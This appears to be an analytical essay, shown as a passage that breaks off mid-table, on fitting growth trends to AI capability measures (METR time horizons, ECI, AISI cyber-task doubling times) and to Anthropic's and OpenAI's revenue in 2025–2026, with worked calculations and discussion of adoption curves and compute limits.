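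The 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI assistance therefore explains the timing less well than the headline suggests, and some of the change in slope may have had causes that won't recur. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, also reports disagreement within METR's team. Most of the project's staff came to accept the estimate of about 2x, although METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because research tends to yield diminishing returns.

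METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking these judgements properly. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to state where they depended on redacted material, so Anthropic probably didn't dictate the result, but outsiders still can't refit the line with a different baseline or breakpoint.

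### Why the public trend looks steadier

The public ECI shows no acceleration like the one METR found. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration, although thezvi gives the card's estimate as at least 1.5x. That estimate is compatible with METR's, whose range starts at 1.3. METR reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

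METR's estimate is harder to reconcile with the public ECI, but the two measure different things. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so one company can speed up without changing the trend. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. If the frontier advanced 15 points over the next year and Anthropic caught up, Anthropic would have gained 19 points. That would be about 1.5 times its earlier pace of 12.5 points a year, with no change in the pace of the frontier.

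The two indices also use different tests. Anthropic adapted the Epoch AI index by adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few results link these to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable. Todd faced this problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in the spring of 2026, when outside estimates put Mythos on the public index's existing trend but Anthropic's version made the conclusion less clear. Internal tests may pick up real progress that public benchmarks miss, but they may also resemble the tasks Anthropic trains its models on, which would make progress look faster than it is.

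Unreleased models could account for the rest. If Anthropic's internal models are pulling further ahead of its products, public scores will show the acceleration late or not at all. If this explanation is right, the ECI should rise above its 15-point trend once models as strong as Models 3 and 4 reach the public. If it doesn't, the indices themselves probably differ.

None of this evidence is a good guide to less tidy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that on real tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. This doesn't contradict METR's assessment, because the data come from another company and the assessment covers well-specified tasks. But it is evidence against treating 1.9x as the acceleration of AI progress in general.

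### The revised doubling time for cyber tasks

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reported that newer models had exceeded even that trend.

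The two estimates correspond to growth by factors of 2.8 and 5.9 a year. If the second is right, plans for 2026 based on the first would have been too low by a factor of about two after one year.

A revision this large can occur without the pace itself nearly doubling in three months. Suppose the first estimate covered two years, or three doublings. An average doubling time of 4.7 months over 27 months means 5.7 doublings, so the last three months would have had to contain 2.7 of them, or one every 33 days. A later starting date or a different set of tasks can produce the same revision with a much smaller change in pace. To find out how much of the revision came from new models, an analyst would refit the old models with the new method and then add the new models to that fit.

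Some models have beaten the 4.7-month trend, so it is again unclear whether the level or the slope has changed. Their results could reflect a jump, a faster trend, or a fitted line that was too shallow from the start. A third doubling time fitted through these models would rest on very few points after the break.

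## Fitting a growth curve to company revenue

Revenue is already measured in dollars, so fitting it requires no task suite or success curve. Analysts fit a straight line to the logarithm of revenue, sometimes with a breakpoint, much as they do for time horizons. Most of the difficulty is in the data, because OpenAI and Anthropic release figures irregularly, mix measures that cover different periods, and follow different accounting rules.

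### Run rate and booked revenue

Companies book revenue only for periods that have ended, but they project a run rate from recent weeks. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its usage fees from the past 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI's measure also combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

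When revenue is growing, the run rate is higher than the revenue booked over the past year. If growth is steady at a continuous rate of r per year, then

revenue booked over the past year / current run rate = (1 − e^(−r)) / r

The ratio of revenue over the previous 12 months to the current annual run rate is 58% for a company that grows 3.4-fold a year and 39% for one that grows tenfold. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion, but the company had booked only about $35 billion over the previous 12 months.

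When revenue grows at a steady rate, the ratio of run rate to 12-month revenue stays constant, so both have the same slope on a logarithmic chart. When growth speeds up or slows down, the run rate reflects the change within weeks, while the 12-month total responds slowly. Based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's 12-month revenue at the end of September was about 13 times as high as a year earlier. Its quarterly revenue was 47% higher than in the previous quarter, and its run rate had risen by only 9% in two months. All three figures are correct, but only the last describes growth in August and September.

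Confusing annual revenue with run rate distorts the slope. Primary Ignition's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion, Sevenfold Jump in a Year* (2026) put Anthropic's total revenue for 2025 at roughly $10 billion. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion that year, and the higher figure is close to its year-end run rate of $9 billion. Treating booked revenue as a run rate exaggerates growth. Plotting $4.6 billion at the end of 2025 and the $65 billion run rate at the end of July 2026 gives a doubling time of 55 days, while starting from the $9 billion run rate gives 74 days.

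The same article described $65 billion as seven times the run rate of a year earlier. That multiple fits the $9 billion run rate of seven months earlier. A full year before the $65 billion figure, in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was only about $5.5 billion a year, according to its later accounts.

A run rate is also sensitive to unusual months. Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous claim that one company spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no usage limits for its employees. Multiplied by 12, that bill would add $6 billion to the run rate, or about 13% of the $47 billion Anthropic announced in May.

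Companies can choose when to announce a run rate, and Willison observes that Anthropic often announces one when it raises money. If companies raise money when business is going well, a chart of announced run rates will contain too few points from slow periods. Quarterly accounts avoid this problem because their dates are fixed in advance.

### Leaked figures

Leaks of Anthropic's quarterly revenue were accurate. In August, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and the company later reported $11.555 billion in its filing. For the third quarter, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) quoted a leaked figure of $16.8 billion, compared with $16.956 billion in the filing. Using the leaked third-quarter figure, which was 1% too low, reduces the quarter's growth from 47% to 45% and lengthens the doubling time from 165 days to 169.

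Leaked run rates are riskier because the definition can get lost. In late September 2026, reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. According to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), the Financial Times then reported that the true figure was about $50 billion and that the rest belonged to OpenAI's partners. Freedom Bunker is a weak source for this explanation, but the lower figure matches the Journal's later reporting. The $70 billion figure also circulated as a target, since OpenAI told investors in early October that it expected at least that much by the end of the year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026).

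OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion in August 2025. Growth from there to $50 billion at the end of September 2026 is 3.2x a year. Growth to $70 billion by the same date would be 4.2x a year.

### Who counts the cloud companies' share

Many customers buy AI models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which collect the payment and keep a share. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue (gross) and the cloud company's share as an expense, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives (net). You and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI warn in *An update on AI's most important number* that this difference inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

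Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47%, went through cloud platforms, and that Anthropic paid the platforms about $351 million in fees. If Anthropic had booked only what was left after the fees, its revenue would have been roughly 8% lower.

If Freedom Bunker's account is right, the choice between gross and net revenue matters far more for OpenAI, whose run rate would be $70 billion gross and $50 billion net. Anthropic's gross run rate of $71 billion is 42% higher than OpenAI's net $50 billion. On a gross basis, the two companies would have been almost level at the end of September. If cloud fees took the same share of Anthropic's revenue as in 2025, its net run rate would be about $66 billion, about 31% higher than OpenAI's.

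The accounting rule has little effect on the slope of either company's trend. As with METR's horizons, a constant percentage difference leaves the slope unchanged, so the rule affects the slope only when the share of cloud sales changes. If Anthropic had gone from no cloud sales to the 2025 share within a year in which its gross revenue grew tenfold, its net revenue would have grown 9.2-fold, doubling every 114 days instead of every 110.

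### Epoch AI's fits

Epoch AI fitted an exponential to each company's annualised revenue, starting when the company first reported $1 billion. The revenue figures came from company statements and press reports. The doubling times in the table follow from the yearly growth factors.

| Fit | Yearly factor | 90% interval | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.4x | 3.3x to 3.6x | 207 days | 0.99 |
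| Anthropic | 10x | 8x to 12x | 110 days | 0.98 |
| Anthropic after July 2025 | 7x | not given | 130 days | not given |

The last row comes from a piecewise fit, in which Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly after a breakpoint in July 2025. Epoch AI's BIC comparison favoured this fit by 7 to 1, but it called the evidence weak.

The choice of start date affects the fit here as much as it does for time horizons. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), found a breakpoint at the end of 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew at 13.8x a year over the ten months before the breakpoint and 3.2x a year afterwards. A single line through both periods would have overstated the later growth. Using the slower rate, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $21 billion.

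Two exponentials with different growth rates must eventually cross. If OpenAI's revenue is L times Anthropic's, the crossing comes after

ln L / (r_A − r_O) years

where r_A and r_O are the continuous growth rates of Anthropic and OpenAI. At 10x and 3.4x a year, a twofold lead disappears in about eight months. If Anthropic grows at 7x instead, it takes almost a year. Epoch AI's fits put the crossing in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. On the slower trend the date moved to December.

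The crossing date depends on whether revenue is measured gross or net. By the same formula, at Epoch AI's growth rates, measuring Anthropic's revenue net would delay the crossing by about a month, while measuring OpenAI's revenue gross, at 1.4 times its net figure, would delay it by nearly four months.

### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and had passed $30 billion by 6 April, according to announcements Willison collected. If it grew steadily between those dates, it was about $28 billion at the end of March. You and Bye put the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at around $55 billion at that time, so OpenAI's was about the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore moved ahead around the end of March, although rounding in the reported figures could shift the date by a week or two.

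| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | $9 billion | about $21 billion |
| End of March | about $28 billion | about $28 billion |
| End of July to mid-August | $65 billion | just over $40 billion |
| 30 September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| 31 October | $81 billion | about $50 billion |

Epoch AI's central forecast for the crossing was more than four months too late, and its revenue figure was more than 50% too high. The actual date fell inside the forecast's interval, but the interval was 14 months wide, so this is only weak evidence of accuracy. Anyone who relied on the Primary Ignition article, which reported in August that Anthropic was ahead for the first time, would have judged the forecast almost perfect.

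Almost all of the error came from Anthropic. In August, OpenAI's run rate was close to the $43 billion on its fitted line, while Anthropic's was about 50% above that figure.

The breakpoint model, which the BIC had favoured, gave the worse forecast, but it described past growth accurately. Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, equivalent to 6.7x a year and close to Epoch AI's 7x. Growth then picked up in early 2026. The BIC can measure the evidence that a trend has changed, but it can't predict whether the change will last.

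Epoch AI had cautioned that such high growth rates often fall as companies get larger, and that its intervals covered only the noise in the data. It also cited the companies' own more modest plans for 2026, in which OpenAI's revenue would grow by a factor of about 2.2 and Anthropic's by at most 4. The expectation of a slowdown was sound for OpenAI, whose run rate had grown by a factor of 2.4 by the end of November, but badly wrong for Anthropic, whose run rate had grown ninefold by the end of October.

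OpenAI has not regained the lead in run rate, as the companies themselves measure it. It narrowed the gap in the third quarter, but its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Freedom Bunker describes a reversal in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenAI's share of business spending there, relative to Anthropic, rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% after the September launch of GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter handles only a small part of either company's sales, so this is not evidence that OpenAI overtook Anthropic in total revenue.

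OpenAI's pause in growth would barely change a curve fitted to several years of data. Infobae calculates that OpenAI needed to grow 40% in three months to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Epoch AI's trend of 3.4x a year amounts to 36% a quarter, so meeting the target required growth to stay roughly on trend, but there was no growth for two months. A line fitted to seven OpenAI run rates from the end of 2023 to September 2026 gives growth of 3.3x a year. Adding the flat November figure lowers that only to 3.2x, and R² is still 0.995.

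### The two companies combined

Some of Anthropic's growth came from winning customers who might otherwise have paid OpenAI. To remove this effect, You and Bye add the two companies' run rates. The last row below uses the same method with the October figures.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth, as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7x |
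| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5x |
| January to October 2026 | $30 billion to $131 billion | 5.9x |

The sum mixes Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue, so it doesn't measure what customers spend. If customers switch from OpenAI to Anthropic through a cloud platform, the sum rises even if their spending stays the same.

Adding the companies' revenues together also creates some acceleration. When two exponentials grow at different rates, the faster one becomes a larger part of the total, so the total's growth rate rises towards the faster rate. If OpenAI had grown from $5.5 billion at a constant 3.4x a year from the start of 2025, and Anthropic from $1 billion at a constant 10x, their combined run rate would have grown 4.4-fold in 2025 and 5.7-fold in 2026, although neither company had sped up. Actual combined growth was faster than that over the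 first eight months of 2026, but about the same over the first ten.

The growth rate also changed within 2026, which yearly factors don't show. You and Bye calculate that the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to nearly double again. It rose by only about 25% between the August estimate and the end of October. That is equivalent to 2.4x to 2.9x a year, depending on the exact date of the August figures, and is slower than in any period in the table.

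### A worked example with Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's accounts are the best data for a fit because they use the same definition of revenue for every quarter. The company filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives most of the filed figures to the nearest million dollars. Revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the full-year figure minus the figure for the first nine months. The second-quarter figure comes from documents Fortune described, and the first-quarter figure is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

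To fit the trend, number the quarters from 1 to 7 and take the base-2 logarithm of each quarter's revenue. The sums in the least-squares formula are 26.01 and 28, so the slope is 0.929 doublings per quarter. A quarter lasts 91.3 days on average, which gives a doubling time of

91.3 / 0.929 ≈ 98 days

This is equivalent to growth of about 13x a year.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Doubling time at that pace | Fitted line ($ billion) |
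|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.376 | | | 0.37 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.787 | 109% | 86 days | 0.71 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.382 | 76% | 112 days | 1.36 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.040 | 48% | 163 days | 2.59 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 132% | 75 days | 4.92 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 144% | 71 days | 9.37 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 47% | 165 days | 17.85 |

The line has an R² of 0.99. Its 95% interval for the doubling time, calculated from the scatter of the points, is 88 to 111 days. This interval describes the average pace over the whole period. All six of Anthropic's quarterly doubling times fall outside it, although those of 86 and 112 days are close.

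Leaving out the third quarter of 2026 only changes the doubling time from 98 days to 97. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Revenue for the quarter was still only 5% below the line because it had been 23% above it in the second quarter. A point can be close to the line even when the current slope is quite different, so an analyst needs to look at how the gaps between the points and the line change from one quarter to the next.

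A test for a smooth bend would also miss the slowdown. Adding a t² term reduces the sum of squared errors by 6%, but with seven points the BIC favors the extra term only if the reduction is at least 24%. A single bend can't describe growth that slowed, sped up and slowed again.

Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion (four times $16.956 billion), about 4% above the $65 billion run rate reported for the end of July. That 4% covers only about one month of growth, from mid-July to mid-August. A quarter's revenue reflects the average over three months, so it represents mid-August. A run rate calculated from the past 28 days represents a date about two weeks before the period ends, so the July and September run rates represent the middle of those months. Steady growth between them gives about $68 billion for mid-August, which agrees with the booked revenue.

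This agreement also makes it possible to date the slowdown more precisely. The 47% quarterly growth compares two three-month averages, so it includes growth from May and June. Between the end of July and the end of September, the run rate rose only from $65 billion to $71 billion, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. The slowdown was therefore sharper than it appears in the quarterly figures. Growth picked up in October, when the run rate rose 14% to $81 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is a doubling time of 163 days, still much longer than the fitted 98 days.

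One slow quarter isn't enough to establish a new trend. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was almost exactly as slow, at 48%, and revenue then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. Extrapolating from that slow quarter would have given $4.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, when actual revenue was $11.6 billion. Seasonal effects could also play a part, and less than two years of quarterly data isn't enough to separate them from a change in trend. According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

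The long fit and the recent pace give very different forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2026. The fitted line reaches $34 billion, which would require an average run rate of about $136 billion. If October's pace continues, revenue will be about $23 billion, or 35% more than in the third quarter. The October run rate is closer to what the lower forecast requires, but $23 billion would still fall within the line's 95% prediction interval of $20 billion to $57 billion. A report that gives the 98-day doubling time should also give the latest quarter's 165 days, since the difference is not visible in either the R² or the interval.

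## Judging what revenue growth says about capability

Revenue growth is an unreliable guide to AI progress, though people often read fast growth as evidence of fast progress because better models should sell better. Revenue can keep growing for years after models stop improving, and its growth can slow while they improve quickly.

### Customers, use and price

A company's revenue is the product of three quantities:

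revenue = number of customers × use per customer × price per unit of use

Their growth factors multiply. A company that doubles its customers, triples the use per customer and halves its prices grows threefold.

A better model can increase revenue by attracting customers whose work was too hard for earlier models and by taking on longer tasks for existing ones. It can also raise or lower prices. *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that one of its latest models completes tasks 40% more cheaply than its predecessor. Customers would have to run 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them as before.

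Even with Anthropic's own figures, it is hard to tell how much revenue growth came from new customers and how much from heavier use. Financial Express reports that the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. This 12.5-fold increase nearly matches the 13-fold increase in 12-month revenue, but it doesn't show that new customers explain nearly all the growth, because the count also rises when an existing customer's spending grows from, say, $20,000 to $180,000.

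However, heavier use by existing customers probably contributed more to Anthropic's revenue growth than new customers did. The company's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900%, meaning that their spending had grown ninefold. If the measure covers all of Anthropic's revenue, customers it already had a year earlier account for about 70% of the latest total (9 divided by 13). Heavier use can also reverse quickly, because 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage fees.

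### How revenue can grow without better models

New products take time to spread. The standard description is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass devised to forecast first purchases of durable goods. If F is the share of eventual customers who have adopted a product by time t, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p is the rate at which people adopt on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly existing users influence others. The last factor shrinks as fewer people are left to adopt. When p is zero, the equation gives the logistic curve. Sales of a durable good follow dF/dt, because each customer buys once. AI customers pay for as long as they use the product, so revenue follows F if prices and use per customer stay constant.

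Suppose a company releases one model and never improves it, with p = 0.02 and q = 1 per year (invented values). F reaches 3% after one year, 12% after two, 28% after three and 53% after four. Revenue grows 3.5-fold in the second year, about as fast as OpenAI's long-run trend, and 1.9-fold in the fourth, even though the model's capability has not changed.

You and Bye likewise think revenue from today's models would almost certainly keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. They also argue that if capability and revenue both grow briskly for another year, taking the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic above $300 billion a year, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if capability then stopped improving. This assumes customers would by then be spending less than about a third of what they eventually will.

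### One adoption curve or a stack of them

The main question for You and Bye is whether each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve or the whole market for frontier AI saturates. They see two curves so far. In the first, OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, passed $1 billion a year in 2023 after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. The second began in late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents good enough for a much larger market.

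A sum of S-curves looks exponential only if each new market is larger than the last. The table uses the Bass curve above and gives the first market a size of 100.

| Year | One model, never improved | New market of equal size every two years | New market four times as large every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 53 | 65 | 100 |
| 6 | 90 | 155 | 489 |
| 8 | 99 | 253 | 2,053 |

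With markets of equal size, revenue ends up growing by a constant amount, 100 every two years. Only the last column approaches a constant growth rate, fourfold every two years. Steady capability gains therefore produce exponential revenue only if each gain opens a market several times the size of the last.

Some products have no successor of that kind. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) gives the example of Gilead Sciences, whose revenue rose from $11 billion to $25 billion in one year because of a new hepatitis C drug. Its revenue then levelled off and declined over the next two years.

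The same article's rough estimate of the market's size can be used to test the saturation view. If AI raises productivity by 10% on tasks that people can do remotely, which make up about a fifth of the $110 trillion world economy, and the seller keeps a tenth of the gain, revenue could reach $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together were at $105 billion in August 2026, or 48% of that. On a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling of $220 billion, their growth rate should have fallen by almost half. Instead, they had grown faster since January than in either of the two previous years, so the ceiling was either much higher than $220 billion or rising as models improved. Epoch AI called its inputs speculative and expected the eventual market to be much larger.

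*Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. This fits a new adoption curve for each model, but the figure would be the same if customers moved their existing work to the latest release without spending any more.

### Ten times the revenue for 15 ECI points

The AI Futures Project links revenue to capability directly. It fits an exponential function from the ECI to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, and finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points so far. If C is the index and R₀ is revenue when the index stood at C₀, then

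R = R₀ · 10^((C − C₀)/15)

Each point adds about 17% to revenue, and 4.5 points double it. The group uses this to forecast when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers, by guessing how much revenue such a company would have at that point. This method improves on extrapolating revenue over time because its revenue forecast accounts for a slowdown in data-centre construction or a speed-up from AI-assisted research.

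The relation fit one recent year well. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 a year later. An 11-point gain implies 5.4-fold revenue growth, and the leading company's run rate rose 5-fold, from $13 billion (OpenAI) to $65 billion (Anthropic). But this good fit depends on switching from OpenAI to Anthropic partway through, since OpenAI's revenue only tripled while Anthropic's grew about 12-fold.

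A more basic weakness is that both quantities rose steadily over the same few years. Any two such series fit each other closely, so the fit can't show how much of the growth came from better models and how much from the spread of existing ones. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the exponential form is an assumption. At 15 points a year, the relation implies tenfold annual growth, but the group expects a slowdown and uses a median of 5x to 7x for the current rate.

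They also point out that the relation leaves out the share of computing power a company uses to serve customers and how much it earns from that share.

### The limit set by compute

An AI company can't sell more computing power than it has, so its revenue is also

revenue = total compute × share sold to customers × revenue per unit sold

If a company's revenue grows faster than its compute, it must be using a larger share of that compute to serve customers, earning more revenue per unit of compute used to serve them, or both. It can earn more per unit by charging more or by serving customers more efficiently.

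The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimated from supply deals that Anthropic's compute, measured by the electrical power the data centres draw, would grow from 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade. The timing is uncertain, but this is roughly a doubling every year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue could grow tenfold a year only if its revenue per gigawatt grew about fivefold a year.

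Anthropic recently improved by about that much, measured in dollars. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that compute spending as a share of sales fell from 251% in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue grew 31-fold over those five quarters, the product of a 5.9-fold increase in compute spending and a 5.2-fold increase in revenue per dollar of compute, from $0.40 to $2.08. On a logarithmic scale, each of these two increases accounts for about half of the revenue growth.

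Repeating that improvement would bring spending on compute down to 9% of sales. Better models could help, and Anthropic credits its models with making its technology cheaper to develop and serve. But the share of compute sold to customers can't exceed 100%, and raising it leaves less for research. A company can therefore increase this year's revenue in a way that weakens next year's models.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter

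Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Understanding AI (2026) calls the cause of this slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances, because demand for products such as Claude Code could be nearing saturation.

Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing attributes its growth to higher usage, partly offset by about $600 million in price reductions and contractual discounts. Adding that money back raises third-quarter growth only to 52%. Even 52% may overstate what growth would have been without the cuts, since lower prices probably encouraged some customers to use more.

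Scarce compute clearly raised costs. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. But Anthropic also offered discounts, which it would have had little reason to do if a lack of capacity had been the main limit on sales. Older contracts may have required some of those discounts, so a lack of compute could still have partly limited sales.

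Competition fits the timing better. thezvi blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, Claude Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. Hindustan Times adds that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had grown tenfold since early August, and that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft were steering employees towards in-house alternatives. OpenAI gained ground on Anthropic in August and September, then stalled in October, while Anthropic grew quickly again after releasing Claude Opus 5.5.

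The two companies' combined run rate also slowed, which customers switching between them doesn't explain. In-house tools may explain part of the slowdown, and so may saturation. Companies had begun to monitor their AI spending and limit what engineers could use. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a way into a much bigger market beyond coding. On the stacked-curve view, the market for coding agents may have started to level off before the next market opened.

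Net revenue retention of 900% doesn't rule out full saturation, because it compares spending with a year earlier and so is slow to reflect a slowdown. If Anthropic's revenue hadn't grown in the third quarter, and existing customers' share of it had stayed the same, 12-month retention would still have been about 760%. Anthropic's faster growth in October is better evidence against full saturation, though it covers only one month.

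Anthropic also mentions seasonality in its filing. The Irish Times objects that seasonal patterns are normal in mature businesses but not in companies growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue from the previous year gives seasonality little support, because it grew faster in the third quarter of 2025 than in the fourth.

Competition is the best-supported explanation for Anthropic's share of the slowdown, and price cuts contributed a small, measurable amount. The figures can't yet show whether the combined slowdown marks a ceiling or a gap between two adoption curves.

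### Inferring capability from revenue

Revenue growth slowed during a year in which METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Growth slowed partly because the newest models were unreleased. They brought in no revenue, and training them used computing power that Anthropic could otherwise have sold. But Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement in public models too, so unreleased models can't be the whole explanation.

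The table shows how misleading revenue growth can be as a measure of capability. It applies the AI Futures Project's relation in reverse to convert run-rate growth in 2026 into the ECI gain it would imply, and compares that gain with a steady 15 points a year.

| Period in 2026 | Gain at 15 points a year | Implied by Anthropic's run rate | Implied by OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 3.8 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
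| August and September | 2.5 | 0.6 | |
| October | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| January to October | 12.5 | 14.3 | 5.7 |

Anthropic's revenue would have suggested that progress had doubled in speed early in the year and almost stopped by late summer. Measuring over a longer period evens out these swings but doesn't remove the difference between the companies. Over ten months, Anthropic's run rate implies 2.5 times as much progress as OpenAI's, and their combined run rate implies 9.6 points. The difference between the companies is larger than the 1.9-fold acceleration METR measured, so revenue could not have confirmed or ruled out a change of that size.

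## Checking what a doubling of the time horizon means

Readers of METR's chart usually assume that every doubling of the time horizon is an equal gain in ability, and that these gains carry over to work outside METR's task suite. Two statisticians checked the first assumption in 2026 by reanalysing METR's data. Evidence on the second comes from other sets of tasks and, since September 2026, from success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for the work their researchers hand to AI.

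### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f that the data could bend:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here α is a model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function is a monotone spline, which can steepen or flatten but never decrease. All 26 models share the same f and slope β. METR had earlier tried splines without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model.

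In a second version, each task also has its own difficulty. The idea comes from item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. A task's difficulty is the value of f at its human time plus two deviations, one for the task's family and one for the task itself. This version also allows for the fact that repeated runs by one model at one task tend to agree. In METR's data, 83% of these sets of runs are all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

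The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for example, that making a task ten times as long usually divides a model's odds of success by 4, but going from 3 to 30 minutes divides them by only 1.3. A model with a 3-minute horizon that improves its odds on every task by a factor of 1.3 will then reach a 30-minute horizon. Where the usual factor of 4 applies, the same improvement lengthens the horizon by about 55%.

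Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions by dividing METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curves to four groups and predicting the results in the fifth. Two of their scores measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the results. Two others penalised failures on tasks shorter than the estimated 50% or 80% horizon and passes on longer ones. They calculated each score with three different task weightings, and both versions beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the flat stretch is no reason to revise the horizons of 2026.

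### Predictiveness and comparability

The flat stretch is part of a wider problem of whether human time is a good measure of AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for this. They assume three: the tasks represent real work, one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well enough, and human time means the same thing for every task. They test the other two, which they call predictiveness and comparability.

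Predictiveness means that human time predicts how likely an AI is to succeed. Where it doesn't, two models can have very different horizons and almost the same performance. With the invented numbers above, the chances of success are:

| | Model with a 3-minute horizon | Model with a 30-minute horizon |
|---|---|---|
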